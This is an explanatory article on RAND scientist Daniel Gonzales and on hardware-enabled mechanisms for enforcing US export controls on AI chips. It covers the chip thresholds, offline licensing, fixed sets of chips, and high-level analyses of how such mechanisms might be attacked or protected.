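# Daniel Gonzales on hardware-enabled mechanisms for governing AI chips

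## Gonzales's career at RAND and the export rules on AI chips

Daniel Gonzales is a physicist by training and a senior scientist at RAND, a US nonprofit research organization that works largely for government. He and six colleagues wrote *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a working paper that RAND published in January 2024. It discusses enforcing export rules through AI chips themselves, the processors that do the large parallel calculations used in artificial intelligence. A hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM) is a feature built into a chip or the hardware around it that enforces or checks a rule about who may use the chip, where, or how. Gabriel Kulp is the first author and Gonzales the second, and all seven present their views jointly.

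Gonzales studied physics at Stanford and earned a doctorate in theoretical physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He is also a professor of policy analysis at the RAND School of Public Policy. Much of his earlier work was on military communications. According to *Dan Gonzales*, an older author page on GlobalSecurity.org, he assessed tactical radios, satellite links and the US Army's growing need for bandwidth, and was lead author of a 2005 study of air combat with and without Link 16, a military data link. He has since written on the protection of defense contractors' networks (2020) and on the American and Chinese quantum industries (2022). His current RAND biography, *Daniel Gonzales*, also lists among his subjects the supply chain for AI chips and hardware-enabled mechanisms for "controlling and geolocating" them.

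### From phone networks to microchips

Gonzales studied mobile phone networks before he worked on the control of chips. In *Securing 5G*, Gonzales, Brackup and colleagues (2022) compared the positions of American and Chinese companies in fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks and examined what they meant for security. They divided the technology into five layers. The top layer is network equipment, which consists of the base stations that exchange radio signals with phones and the core network, whose servers identify users and manage their connections. Below it are phones, phone operating systems, microchip design, and foundries, which are factories that make chips to other companies' designs.

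| Layer | Figures in the study | The authors' judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Network equipment | World market, 2020: Huawei 31%, Ericsson 29%, Nokia 23%, ZTE 9%, Samsung 4% | Chinese market lead; no large US supplier |
| Phones | Units sold, August 2021: Samsung 18%, Xiaomi 16%, Apple 15%, OPPO 10%, vivo 10% | Chinese market lead; US technology lead |
| Operating systems | July 2021: Google 72.2%, Apple 26.9% | US lead in market and technology |
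| Chip design | Five of nine leading designers are American | US lead in market and technology |
| Foundries | Contract market: TSMC 54.1%, Samsung 15.9%, GlobalFoundries 7.7%, UMC 7.4%, SMIC 4.5% | Both countries depend on foreign suppliers |

The authors thought the United States was weakest at the top and the bottom. American carriers had to buy their networks from Ericsson, Nokia or Samsung, and the first two were competing abroad with Huawei. The study cites a *Wall Street Journal* estimate that Huawei had received more than $75 billion in Chinese state support, which reportedly let it undercut competitors by as much as 30 percent. If Ericsson or Nokia failed, American carriers would have few trusted sellers left.

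Only two foundries, TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea, could make the 7-nanometer logic chips that 5G phones needed. (Smaller nanometer figures denote newer generations of manufacturing.) The US government had leverage over both because their production lines relied on American tools. In May 2020 it began to require a license for chips made abroad for Huawei with US technology, and TSMC complied. Huawei, which had been the world's second-largest phone maker, had dropped out of the top five by August 2021, and its newest phone, the P50, had no 5G modem. Gonzales and colleagues called the US advantage tenuous because it would last only as long as American firms led in chipmaking equipment.

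They wanted Huawei kept out of networks because a supplier can still have access to network equipment after selling it. A back door is a hidden way around a network's security controls. American law requires equipment makers to build in access points for police wiretaps, and in 2020 US officials alleged that Huawei had secretly used such points for more than a decade. A "front door" is harder to object to because it is a legitimate connection that the supplier keeps for maintenance. The supplier also sends software updates through it, so equipment that was clean on delivery can be compromised later without the customer's knowledge.

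This access would be very useful in the core network, where one function stores the encryption keys for every phone's sessions. A supplier with a copy of those keys could decrypt messages or track officials and exiles. The operator would struggle to notice, because nearly all traffic inside the core is encrypted. A monitoring system would need the keys too, and sharing them would breach 5G's security design.

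Some allied governments had considered a compromise that would keep Huawei equipment out of the network core but allow Huawei base stations at the edge. The authors judged that this would reduce the risk of espionage but not end it. Session keys pass through the base station when a phone connects, and malicious code there could copy them, though writing such code would take time, money and skilled programmers. They thought sabotage was less likely than spying, because a supplier could probably shut down a customer's network only once or twice before the customer found out. The supplier's business would suffer lasting damage, so it would save the attack for a war or a crisis.

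The evidence includes a confidential report by the consultancy Capgemini, which claimed that Huawei could have monitored calls of the 6.5 million users of KPN, a Dutch carrier. It was unknown whether that access came from design or from accidental flaws. In 2017 the African Union found that data from its headquarters, which Huawei had equipped, had been going to servers in Shanghai between midnight and 2 a.m. each night. The paper calls this a "possible example" of the front door. Its base-station scenarios are hypothetical, as it acknowledges, and Huawei has denied the American accusations against it. The paper also wrongly describes Huawei as convicted in 2003 of stealing software code from the American company Cisco. Cisco had brought a civil suit, which the companies settled in 2004.

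Gonzales and colleagues recommended a selective export policy to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces US export controls. They argued that BIS should keep its sanctions on Huawei but let American firms continue selling chips to Chinese phone makers that it had not sanctioned, provided that those companies built no network infrastructure and had no history of espionage. The sales would support Qualcomm, the leading American designer of phone chips, and its smaller peers, and would weaken Beijing's incentive to pay for an advanced chip industry of its own.

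Resale was the weak point, since a chip sold legally to one Chinese company could end up at Huawei. The authors made a suggestion that anticipated the 2024 paper: American phone chips could contain the circuitry of a trusted platform module, a security component that holds cryptographic keys and can provide evidence of a device's state. On first activation, the chip would report what kind of device it was in, which might reveal a Qualcomm chip in a Huawei phone. The authors gave the idea only a few sentences and did not discuss how Huawei might block or forge the report. The suggestion is still a hardware check on an export rule, although it would detect a violation after the fact and would not stop the phone from working.

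The authors also wanted federal incentives for advanced foundries in the United States, at least one of them foreign-owned, and help for Intel and GlobalFoundries if they asked. Congress funded such incentives in the CHIPS and Science Act, which became law in August 2022.

Their account of Huawei became outdated faster. They cited experts who put Chinese chipmakers about a decade behind the leaders, and SMIC, the best Chinese foundry, was then making 14-nanometer chips. In August 2023 Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with 5G speeds and a 7-nanometer processor from SMIC. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so SMIC made the processor with older ones, at a higher cost. Huawei has also moved away from Google's Android, as Gonzales and colleagues had warned it might under a long ban. In 2024 it released a version of its own HarmonyOS that no longer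 runs Android apps.

Huawei also allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC after losing legal access to its production lines, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. The reporting chips described in the 2022 study would not have helped, because Huawei had reportedly designed these AI chips itself, and the deception took place at the foundry, before there was any finished device to report.

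In the same year Gonzales co-wrote a shorter paper on what dependence on foreign foundries meant for the Pentagon. Mondschein, Welburn and Gonzales (2022), in *Securing the Microelectronics Supply Chain*, started from the decline in the US share of world chipmaking capacity, from about 38 percent in 1990 to 12 percent in 2020, and raised four issues:

- When does the country need factories of its own, and when is it enough to manage the risks of buying abroad? Earthquakes, droughts and cyberattacks can all interrupt supply, and the authors thought that better information about suppliers might be more feasible than reversing patterns of trade.
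- Does the military need the newest chips, or can it live with a lag of several generations? It needs both old and new, they answered. Electronics for space use features of 90 to 180 nanometers, while AI needs chips below 10.
- Who should coordinate the work? Responsibility lay scattered across the Pentagon and the rest of the government.
- Which mix of policies would serve US strategic goals? In December 2021 the government had not yet defined those goals for microelectronics, so nobody could measure progress toward them.

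If the computing power behind advanced AI depends on chips that very few factories can make, a government with influence over those factories and their customers can decide who gets that computing power.

### The rules on AI chips

Export controls are laws that require a government license to send certain goods or technology to certain countries or users. BIS develops and enforces the controls on advanced chips with offices from six other departments, including Defense, Energy and State, according to *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* (2024), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. BIS has issued these controls as "interim final" rules, which it can enforce before the public comment period ends.

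Every controlled item has an export control classification number, or ECCN. ECCN 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and 4A090 covers computers, circuit assemblies and components that contain them. BIS created both in October 2022, in a rule meant to slow China's military modernization. The rule initially applied to chips with both fast computation and fast links to other chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded with the A800 and H800, models for the Chinese market that had slower links but about the same computing power.

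A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replaced the test. The new one ignores the speed of the links and rests on two numbers, the first of which is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, D = A × B + C, which is the basic step in running a neural network. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count this as two operations. 2 × MacTOPS is therefore normally the headline speed on a chip's data sheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

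The second number, performance density, is TPP divided by the area in square millimeters of the chip's logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Only dies with modern, non-planar transistors count toward the area. The rules use performance density to cover smaller chips that are powerful for their size, which a buyer could otherwise combine in large numbers.

| Category | TPP | Performance density |
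|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Nvidia's A100, a data-center chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, according to its data sheet. Its TPP is therefore 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800. The TPP is the same at 8 bits, because the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. The die measures 826 square millimeters, for a performance density of about 6.04. The A100 falls under 3A090.a on either test, and so does the A800, whose slower links no longer affect the outcome. A server with one A100 falls under 4A090.

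Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, falls just below these limits. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, against a threshold of 2,400. Its density, about 2.9, is also too low to meet the remaining test.

3A090 does not cover chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are neither designed nor marketed for data centers. For some other chips, including data-center chips in 3A090.b, BIS created a license exception that requires exporters to notify it before shipping to China. Otherwise, exporters need a license to ship to China and several dozen other destinations. In the 2023 rule, BIS set a presumption of denial for countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and a presumption of approval for most of the others. The presumption of denial also applied to companies headquartered in the embargoed countries, wherever they operate.

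BIS has changed the controls repeatedly since then. It issued corrections in April 2024, and that December it added the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside AI chips as 3A090.c. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration extended the license requirement for the most powerful chips to nearly the whole world, but the Trump administration rejected this in May. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a license, then let sales resume that summer. In January 2026 BIS dropped the presumption of denial for certain exports to China, including Nvidia's much faster H200, and began to review them case by case.

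### A request for technical solutions

The 2023 rule also asked the public several questions, including one under the heading "Developing technical solutions to exempt items otherwise classified under ECCNs 3A090 and 4A090." BIS was most worried about the training of large AI models with both civilian and military uses. Developers train such models on thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange intermediate results. A powerful chip that could not join a large group would be far less useful for this purpose, so BIS was willing to consider exempting it.

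The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the example of a product that might hold up to 256 AI chips with fast connections among themselves, but whose communication with anything outside it would be limited to 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction. (An A100 can exchange 600 gigabytes per second with its neighbors.) The devices would use cryptographic signatures to recognize one another, and a tamperproof component in each would hold the private key. A customer could then train small or medium-sized models but could not join many such products into one large machine. BIS asked for specific designs that would be difficult to circumvent, estimates of the time and cost of bringing them to market, and evidence that customers would buy the products. It also invited other hardware-based proposals.

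BIS was now asking for hardware that restricts what its owner can do with it. This goes well beyond the phone chips in *Securing 5G*, which would have reported their location to the authorities. The incentive was also different, because a manufacturer that built in the restriction might gain access to a market that the rule had closed.

BIS extended the deadline for comments from December 18, 2023, to January 17, 2024, the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent told its clients in *Comment Period for BIS Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Items Export Controls Rules*. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), the trade group of American chip companies, submitted its comments on the last day. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, answered the question on technical solutions by arguing that controls on the chip could supplement the existing export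 rules. It also announced a project to develop such controls.

RAND published the paper by Kulp, Gonzales and their colleagues on January 18, one day after the deadline. The subtitle repeats the heading in the rule, with "ECCNs" written out in full. According to RAND's abstract, which is reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the 81-page paper covers the export-control goals that HEMs could serve, the attacks they might face and the protections available. The wording and the date leave little doubt that the paper was a response to the request, but they don't establish that RAND formally submitted it to BIS as a comment. RAND issued it as a working paper. It discusses two mechanisms, offline licensing and the fixed set, and the second is close to the example that BIS had given.

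## Offline licensing and fixed sets of chips

Export controls apply when someone sells or ships a chip. After that, the government has no reliable way of knowing who holds it or how they use it. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, cites a smuggler who bought 2,400 AI chips through a shell company in Malaysia, put them in a data center there to deceive inspectors, then sent them on to China. Exporters check buyers against a US blacklist, but a company formed a few hours earlier will not be on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has therefore extended its license requirements to dozens of countries through which chips might pass, which also burdens the many buyers there who have no connection with China.

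A rule built into the chip would still apply after the sale. It could make a smuggled chip useless, or let a chip do most kinds of work but not help train a very large model. The government might then permit sales it now blocks.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also counts functions built into network cards and switches as HEMs. If a chip already has suitable security features, some mechanisms may need no new hardware, only a change to the firmware, the low-level software that controls a device. Similar technology is common elsewhere. iPhones use it to block unauthorized apps, and Google uses it to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers.

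The 2024 paper gave a broad overview of offline licensing and fixed sets of chips. Later, James Petrie worked out more of the engineering for offline licensing, and O'Gara's group of ten, which included Kulp and Petrie, did the same for the two together.

### Offline licensing

The license is a small digital file that allows a chip to do a certain amount of work. It is separate from an export license, which BIS grants to a seller. Besides the license, the mechanism needs a meter that counts use and a way to slow or stop the chip when the license runs out. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes the process as follows:

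1. The chip generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once, and the owner passes this to the issuer.
2. If the issuer approves, it signs a license for that nonce with a private key that nobody else has.
3. The chip checks the signature with the issuer's public key, which the manufacturer has built into the circuit. A public key can confirm a signature but cannot produce one, so the owner gains nothing by reading it.
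4. A valid license adds to the chip's usage allowance, which starts at zero whenever the power comes on. The chip subtracts from the allowance as it works.
5. At zero, the chip stops until it receives another license.

Without the nonce, an owner could load the same license again and again. Petrie puts the chance that a 128-bit nonce matches an earlier one at about 10⁻²⁵, even after 36 trillion licenses.

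The chip needs no internet connection, because its owner can send the nonce from another computer or carry it out of the building on a storage device. The chip also stops unless it gets a new license, so the issuer can stop a smuggled chip by declining to sign the next one, whereas nobody can reliably send a shutdown signal to a chip in an unknown place, especially if its new owner has disconnected and shielded it.

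Take a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, and suppose that the issuer wants to license it for 90 days of full use. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the allowance is:

10¹⁵ × 7,776,000 ≈ 7.8 × 10²¹ operations

At half load, the same license would last 180 days. The issuer also learns the maximum amount of computing its licensees could have done. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. A run of that size would use up about 12,900 of these allowances.

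A smuggled chip would lose most of its value because a buyer could count on only the work left in its allowance. A 90-day allowance would cover about 5 percent of the life of a chip that would otherwise last five years. In Petrie's 2025 design, the buyer would get none of the allowance, because it resets to zero when someone unplugs the chip to ship it.

This depends on the issuer finding out that the chip is missing. A license is a file, so the shell company in Malaysia could have kept applying as if the chips were still in its data center, then forwarded the licenses to China. Licensing would have forced the smuggler to repeat the lie every few months, giving investigators more chances to catch it, but the issuer would still have needed inspections or a technical check on the chips' location to expose it.

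Rohlf (2024) compares the mechanism to the digital locks on films and games, and points out that it offers no protection unless every sufficiently powerful chip has it, since buyers would choose chips without it.

The choice of meter determines what the issuer can restrict. Candidates in the 2024 paper include running time, energy, arithmetic operations, and the amount of data a chip moves to its memory or to other chips. A meter on traffic between chips would run down quickly during the training of a large model and slowly during other work, while a meter on time or energy would run down at much the same rate for all work. O'Gara and colleagues note that several meters together would be harder to falsify and would give regulators some flexibility if the key inputs to AI development change.

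Chip companies already use licenses of this kind for commercial reasons. Intel, for example, has sold server processors with extra functions that customers pay to unlock. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed much the same mechanism for AI chips, called "operating licenses," in CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), published ten days before RAND's 2024 paper. Under their proposal, a dedicated security module on each chip would stop the chip from operating without up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current license. The issuer could use license renewal to make owners install security fixes.

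### Petrie's firmware version

New hardware takes years to reach the market. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposed a minimal version that manufacturers could deliver as a firmware update, perhaps even to chips they had already sold. Petrie roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six, with deployment possible within a year.

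The license in this design contains a license ID, the ID of one chip, and a number of clock cycles, which are ticks of the chip's internal clock. Petrie's sample license allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about six and a half days on a chip running at 1.75 billion cycles per second. All AI chips can count cycles. The count doesn't measure what kind of work a chip is doing, but Petrie wanted only to switch chips on or off.

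License IDs count upward, and the chip rejects any license whose ID is not higher than the last one it used, so it does not need a nonce here. The chip ID prevents an owner from using one license on thousands of chips.

The design relies on three security features:

- Firmware verification, so that the chip runs only firmware that its manufacturer has signed.
- Rollback protection, so that the owner cannot reinstall an older, signed version that has no license check.
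- Permanent memory that is hard to alter, for the chip's ID and its record of used licenses.

According to Nvidia's documentation, the H100, the successor to the A100, has the first two. Petrie inferred that it also has the third, because rollback protection has to store a version number somewhere. The documentation doesn't show how much of that memory is free, and Petrie guessed at tens or hundreds of bits. If each license permanently uses one bit, 20 bits would cover five years of 90-day licenses, but daily licenses over the same period would need more than 1,800. A chip with too little space could request fresh authorization whenever it starts, as in the nonce design.

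Petrie acknowledged that firmware alone would leave the chip open to physical attack. Someone with the right equipment might interfere with the meter or disable the mechanism that halts the chip, though Petrie expected this to be expensive and hard to repeat on thousands of chips. Owners could also stockpile licenses before a cutoff, unless the issuer demands proof that they have used the old ones. Someone who stole the regulator's private key could sign unlimited licenses, and someone who stole the manufacturer's key could sign firmware that never checks for licenses.

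Chips that are already in use present a harder problem, because their owners have to install the update. Petrie suggested making installation a condition of the warranty or of favorable treatment on future exports. That might persuade a cloud company that buys chips every year, but it wouldn't affect a smuggler, who has no warranty and can keep the old firmware.

Petrie's 2025 design builds the license check into the chip's circuitry. It spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling an essential function such as routing data. One block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up roughly 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Firmware updates can't add these blocks, so the design would protect only future chips.

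### Fixed sets

A chip in a fixed set can be used for as long as it lasts, but it can exchange data at high speed only with a predetermined group of other chips. This limit matters because developers train large models by running copies of the model on many groups of chips and giving each copy different data. After every step, each copy has its own gradients, a long list of corrections to the model's parameters, and the copies have to combine these before the next step.

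*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the traffic for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. During training, each group of chips must send and receive 1.34 terabytes of gradients, at two bytes per parameter, about every 10 seconds. A group of 72 chips answering users' questions with the same model would need only about 1.4 megabytes per second, because questions and answers take up far less space than gradients and the copies of the model do not have to communicate with one another.

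Suppose a group of chips has to transfer 100 gigabytes after every 10 seconds of calculation. At 900 gigabytes per second, the journal American Affairs' figure for Nvidia's chips, the transfer takes about 0.1 seconds. (Nvidia's figure counts both directions, so a one-way transfer takes about twice as long.) At 1 gigabyte per second, the limit in BIS's example, it takes 100 seconds. Each step then lasts 110 seconds instead of about 10, and a three-month training run takes more than two and a half years. Transferring the gradients of DeepSeek-R1 at that limit would take 22 minutes per step, making training over 100 times slower. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which adapts the fixed set for use in treaties, aims for a slowdown of about that size.

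In the version O'Gara and colleagues describe, the manufacturer assembles the chips into a pod and authorizes each one to connect only with the others. A protected component called a root of trust secures the connections. The chips test for altered firmware or an extra chip in the pod and shut down if they detect either. Data can pass between the pod and the outside world only over a slow link. The speed limit has to cover every route out of the pod, including the connection between each chip and its server's main processor, which could otherwise be used to bypass it.

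In large clusters some chips always fail, and a permanently fixed set cannot accept replacements. If the manufacturer adds a way to admit new chips, attackers can target it. O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether anyone can admit new chips securely.

They also discuss an adjustable cap, which limits the number of chips in a cluster without naming them in advance. Each chip has a cryptographic ID, and chips check one another's IDs before they exchange data. Only a trusted authority, such as a regulator, can change the cap. It could be enforced by having every chip encrypt its outgoing traffic. Whoever distributes the decryption keys would then decide how many chips can work together. The H100 can encrypt traffic to and from the server's processor, but not traffic on its fast links to other chips. Nvidia added encryption on those links in its next generation, Blackwell, to protect customers'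 data.

### What a fixed set still allows

Sarbakysh and Moskvin compared the traffic from training a model with the traffic from using one, on four A100s in two linked machines. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the machines. Answering text questions sent about 10 kilobytes per second, and generating images peaked at around 700 kilobytes per second. A limit of 1 megabyte per second allowed all the ordinary use they tried, except for a burst when the model first loaded. The setup was tiny, and the monitoring software ran on machines that a dishonest owner could control, so the test doesn't show whether any lock would be secure.

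Owners could also train models inside the set. Running 256 chips of the kind in the licensing example at full capacity for 90 days would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3, its leading model of 2020. The amount of computation available would rise with each faster generation of chips unless regulators made the sets smaller.

Some ways of improving an existing model may also fit within the limit. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and developers adjust it according to the results, so most of the work is running the model. Another method, LoRA, trains only a small fraction of the parameters. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test either method, and they warn that the limits may not stop them.

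New training methods could undermine the idea further. In one called DiLoCo, each group of chips trains separately for many steps before the groups combine their results. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin had the two machines do this every 500 steps, total traffic between them fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The remaining bursts, at 0.15 to 0.20 gigabytes per second, were still easy to detect with a threshold of 1 megabyte per second, but BIS's limit of 1 gigabyte per second would not have blocked them.

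By the same arithmetic, if the groups trained a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 with an exchange every 500 steps, they would calculate for about 5,000 seconds and then need 1,342 seconds to send their results at BIS's limit. Training would take about 27 percent longer, instead of more than 100 times as long, if the model learned as well from such rare exchanges. A tighter limit would still slow training greatly. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that 256 chips need only about 5 megabytes per second to serve text, and at that speed each exchange would take three days.

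BIS's figure was only an example, but it shows the danger of building a number permanently into hardware. RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* says training across separate data centers has matured rapidly since 2023, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that fixed sets may quickly lose their effect as these methods improve. CNAS therefore favored limits that the exporter could update after the sale. O'Gara and colleagues expect these methods to weaken licensing less, since a chip uses up its allowance wherever the rest of the cluster is.

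### Demands on chip makers and regulators

| | Offline licensing | Fixed set |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents | All use beyond the allowance, or all but slow use | Fast training across more chips than the set contains |
| Allows | Any work until the license runs out | Running models, training smaller ones |
| The chip maker must add | A license check, a meter, a way to halt the chip, protected memory | Chip identities, a limit on every outside link, a method for repairs |
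| Involved after the sale | An issuer, for the life of the chip | Inspectors; also the manufacturer, if it replaces failed chips |

Offline licensing requires more work from the regulator. Someone has to approve applications for perhaps hundreds of thousands of chips, protect the signing keys, and keep the service running, because an interruption could stop legitimate work. Petrie thought the chip maker should not issue licenses, because it might hesitate to refuse its own customers, but it could distribute licenses that a regulator had approved. Several regulators could also share the power to sign, so that a license would be valid only if, say, two-thirds of them agreed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) extends this idea to a group of states that would jointly set the rules for a chip.

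A fixed set needs no issuer, and its owner need not report anything about models or data, but it is harder to engineer. A switch or network card detects only the devices next to it, and data centers mix equipment from different suppliers, so no single component can easily determine the size of a cluster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes relying on cameras, random inspections and checks on the supply of cables. The adjustable cap would adapt better to new training methods, but it requires an authority that can reach the chips after they are sold, much as licensing does.

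O'Gara and colleagues treat both designs as research problems. They leave open what a license should meter, how much work it should allow, how large a pod should be, and how fast its outside link should be. In July 2026, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* still described enforcement mechanisms of this kind as largely policy proposals, without chip designs detailed enough to build.

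## How the mechanisms could be attacked and protected

Hardware security usually protects a computer's owner from outsiders, but a license check or a fixed set has to withstand attacks by the owner, who can open the chip, measure it and ruin a few copies while learning how it works. The owner may also have a government's money and laboratories. They may have several years to try, because AI chips stay in use that long and nobody can redesign their circuits after the sale.

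In analyzing possible attacks for their 2024 RAND paper, Gonzales and his coauthors considered the security that Nvidia's H100 already has, including signed firmware and attestation, a signed report on the chip's state that another computer can check. Nvidia built these features for cloud data centers, where customers share machines. The features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack," they wrote, as quoted by Ansari (2026) in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common kind of AI chip. Gonzales and his coauthors called for more research on keeping HEMs secure when an adversary has the chip.

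How much protection a chip needs depends partly on how much its owner fears being caught tampering with it. CNAS distinguishes three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and badly want to avoid getting caught. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend heavily but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial setting, they don't care who finds out. A cloud company that needs to buy more chips next year has a lot to lose if it is caught, but a military laboratory with smuggled chips has already broken the rules and would have little reason to worry about proof of tampering.

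Petrie designed the 2025 off-switch mainly to resist a secret effort to unlock at least 10,000 chips on a budget of about $1 billion. Petrie treats an open attack by a state as a harder case.

### Classes of attack

| Attack | What the attacker gains | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | A way around the check, often on every chip of that model | Signed firmware, a small amount of security code, testing, updates |
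| Physical interference | A faulty check, an altered circuit or a copied secret | Sensors, sealed enclosures, duplicate checks |
| Stolen signing key | Licenses or firmware that chips accept as genuine | Specialized key-storage hardware, several signers, different keys for different batches |
| Compromised supply chain | A weakness already present when the chip leaves the factory | Design audits, dismantling and imaging of sample chips |

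Processor makers have long tried to isolate sensitive code from the rest of a machine, with mixed results. Ansari points to Intel's SGX, a protected area inside the company's processors in which researchers repeatedly found weaknesses. Rohlf expects a state to extract a chip's firmware and search it for errors, and to target the source code and the devices of the engineers who wrote it. Keeping the code secret would therefore give little protection. O'Gara and colleagues suggest formal verification, a mathematical proof that code behaves as intended, for the most important parts, but they doubt that anyone could verify every component against every kind of attack.

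Physical attacks include disturbing a circuit so that it makes a mistake, editing it with an ion beam, and inferring a secret from the chip's power use. The tools for these attacks are getting cheaper, and chip manufacturers need many of them to find faults in their own products. Petrie's main design prevents the theft of secrets by storing none on the chip. If a design needs a secret, giving each chip a different one limits the damage from a theft.

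Someone who steals the issuer's private key can sign allowances without access to the chips, which is another reason to share the power to sign among several parties. Losing the keys is also dangerous, because nobody could renew the chips' allowances and the chips would stop when their current ones ran out. Petrie therefore recommends keeping backups in several places, although each backup must also be guarded.

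A saboteur at the design firm or the foundry could weaken every chip in a production run. Auditors can compare sample chips with the approved design, but this is getting harder. O'Gara and colleagues note that smaller features and more layers of wiring make it difficult for an attacker to find the security circuits and for a defender to find a hidden change.

Location verification has its own weaknesses. A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a private key. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that whatever holds the key is at most 1,500 kilometers away. An owner can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip appear farther away, and a regulator can treat an unexplained delay as a warning. An unusually fast private connection is more worrying because it can make the chip appear closer than it is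 when servers estimate distance from typical internet speeds, as they often do. Repeated measurements from many servers make this deception harder, but they don't help if the owner has copied the key to a device in an approved country, because that device can reply in place of the missing chip.

### The cost of unlocking 10,000 chips

Rohlf, a security engineer, argued in an April 2024 response to the RAND and CNAS papers that an attacker who finds a software flaw shared by every chip can use it on all of them. If each chip has its own secret that must be extracted with special equipment, the attacker has to repeat the work for every chip. Rohlf's example of such a secret is a physical unclonable function, a circuit that derives a key from tiny accidental differences between chips.

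The total cost is the cost of developing the attack plus the cost per chip times the number of chips. All the figures below are invented:

| | Shared flaw | Different secret in each chip |
|---|---|---|
| Developing the attack | $10 million | $10 million |
| Work on each chip | $100 | $50,000 |
| Total for 10,000 chips | $11 million | $510 million |
| Average per chip | $1,100 | $51,000 |

If an unlocked chip were worth $30,000 to its buyer, exploiting the shared flaw would be profitable and the other attack would lose money. At 100,000 chips, the average costs per chip would be $200 and $50,100, respectively. Time also matters. A laboratory that needed a day for each chip would take 27 years to unlock 10,000 of them, and 50 such laboratories would take almost seven months.

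Rohlf wants the attacker's costs to rise at least in proportion to the number of chips. Giving each chip a different secret cannot guarantee this alone, because a flaw in the circuit or code that checks the secret may let an attacker skip the check on every chip without learning any secrets. The attacker's costs would then be those in the first column.

Fixing such a flaw is difficult when the adversary has the chips. The security module that CNAS proposed would stop a chip with outdated firmware from operating, so owners would have to install updates unless they had already defeated this check. O'Gara and colleagues hope to limit the damage by varying the design and correcting flaws in each new generation of chips, perhaps every two years. Attackers would have to start over on the new chips, but they could keep using the old ones.

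CNAS cited the iPhone's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, as an example of hardware that has largely withstood attack. Rohlf replied that a government trying to escape export controls would spend far more than anyone has spent on unlocking an iPhone. This is a fair objection to the comparison, but it doesn't establish how much an attack on a well-designed AI chip would cost.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

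Petrie's embedded off-switches use thousands of security blocks in a single chip. Each block checks its own licenses, so an attacker has to repeat the work many times within that chip. The transistors that enforce the licenses sit right beside the ones that do the chip's ordinary work, so a clumsy attempt to bypass enforcement may destroy the transistors the chip needs to function. Petrie argues that the design reverses the usual situation, in which an attacker needs to succeed only once but the defender has to succeed every time.

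Suppose, to use another invented figure, that an attacker has a 99.9 percent chance of bypassing any one block without damage. The chance of bypassing all 10,000 is then 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. The attacker's odds improve if the chip can work with some blocks still locked. Manufacturers already sell large chips with a few defective cores switched off, so the blocks would have to control functions that the chip cannot work without.

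The calculation also assumes that the blocks fail independently. Ten thousand copies of one design would share any design error, and Rohlf's objection would apply again. Petrie therefore proposes putting several kinds of block on each chip, with different cryptographic methods, including some meant to resist quantum computers.

One kind of license would use no cryptography. The block and the issuer would share 10,000 secret bits, and each license would have to reveal 50 of them, chosen at random. Petrie allows for about 100 licenses over five years, which is more than one a month. Someone who had recorded all of them would know at most 5,000 bits, so to forge a new license they would know about half of the 50 bits requested and have to guess the other 25. That takes around 2²⁵ attempts, or about a year if the block accepts one attempt per second.

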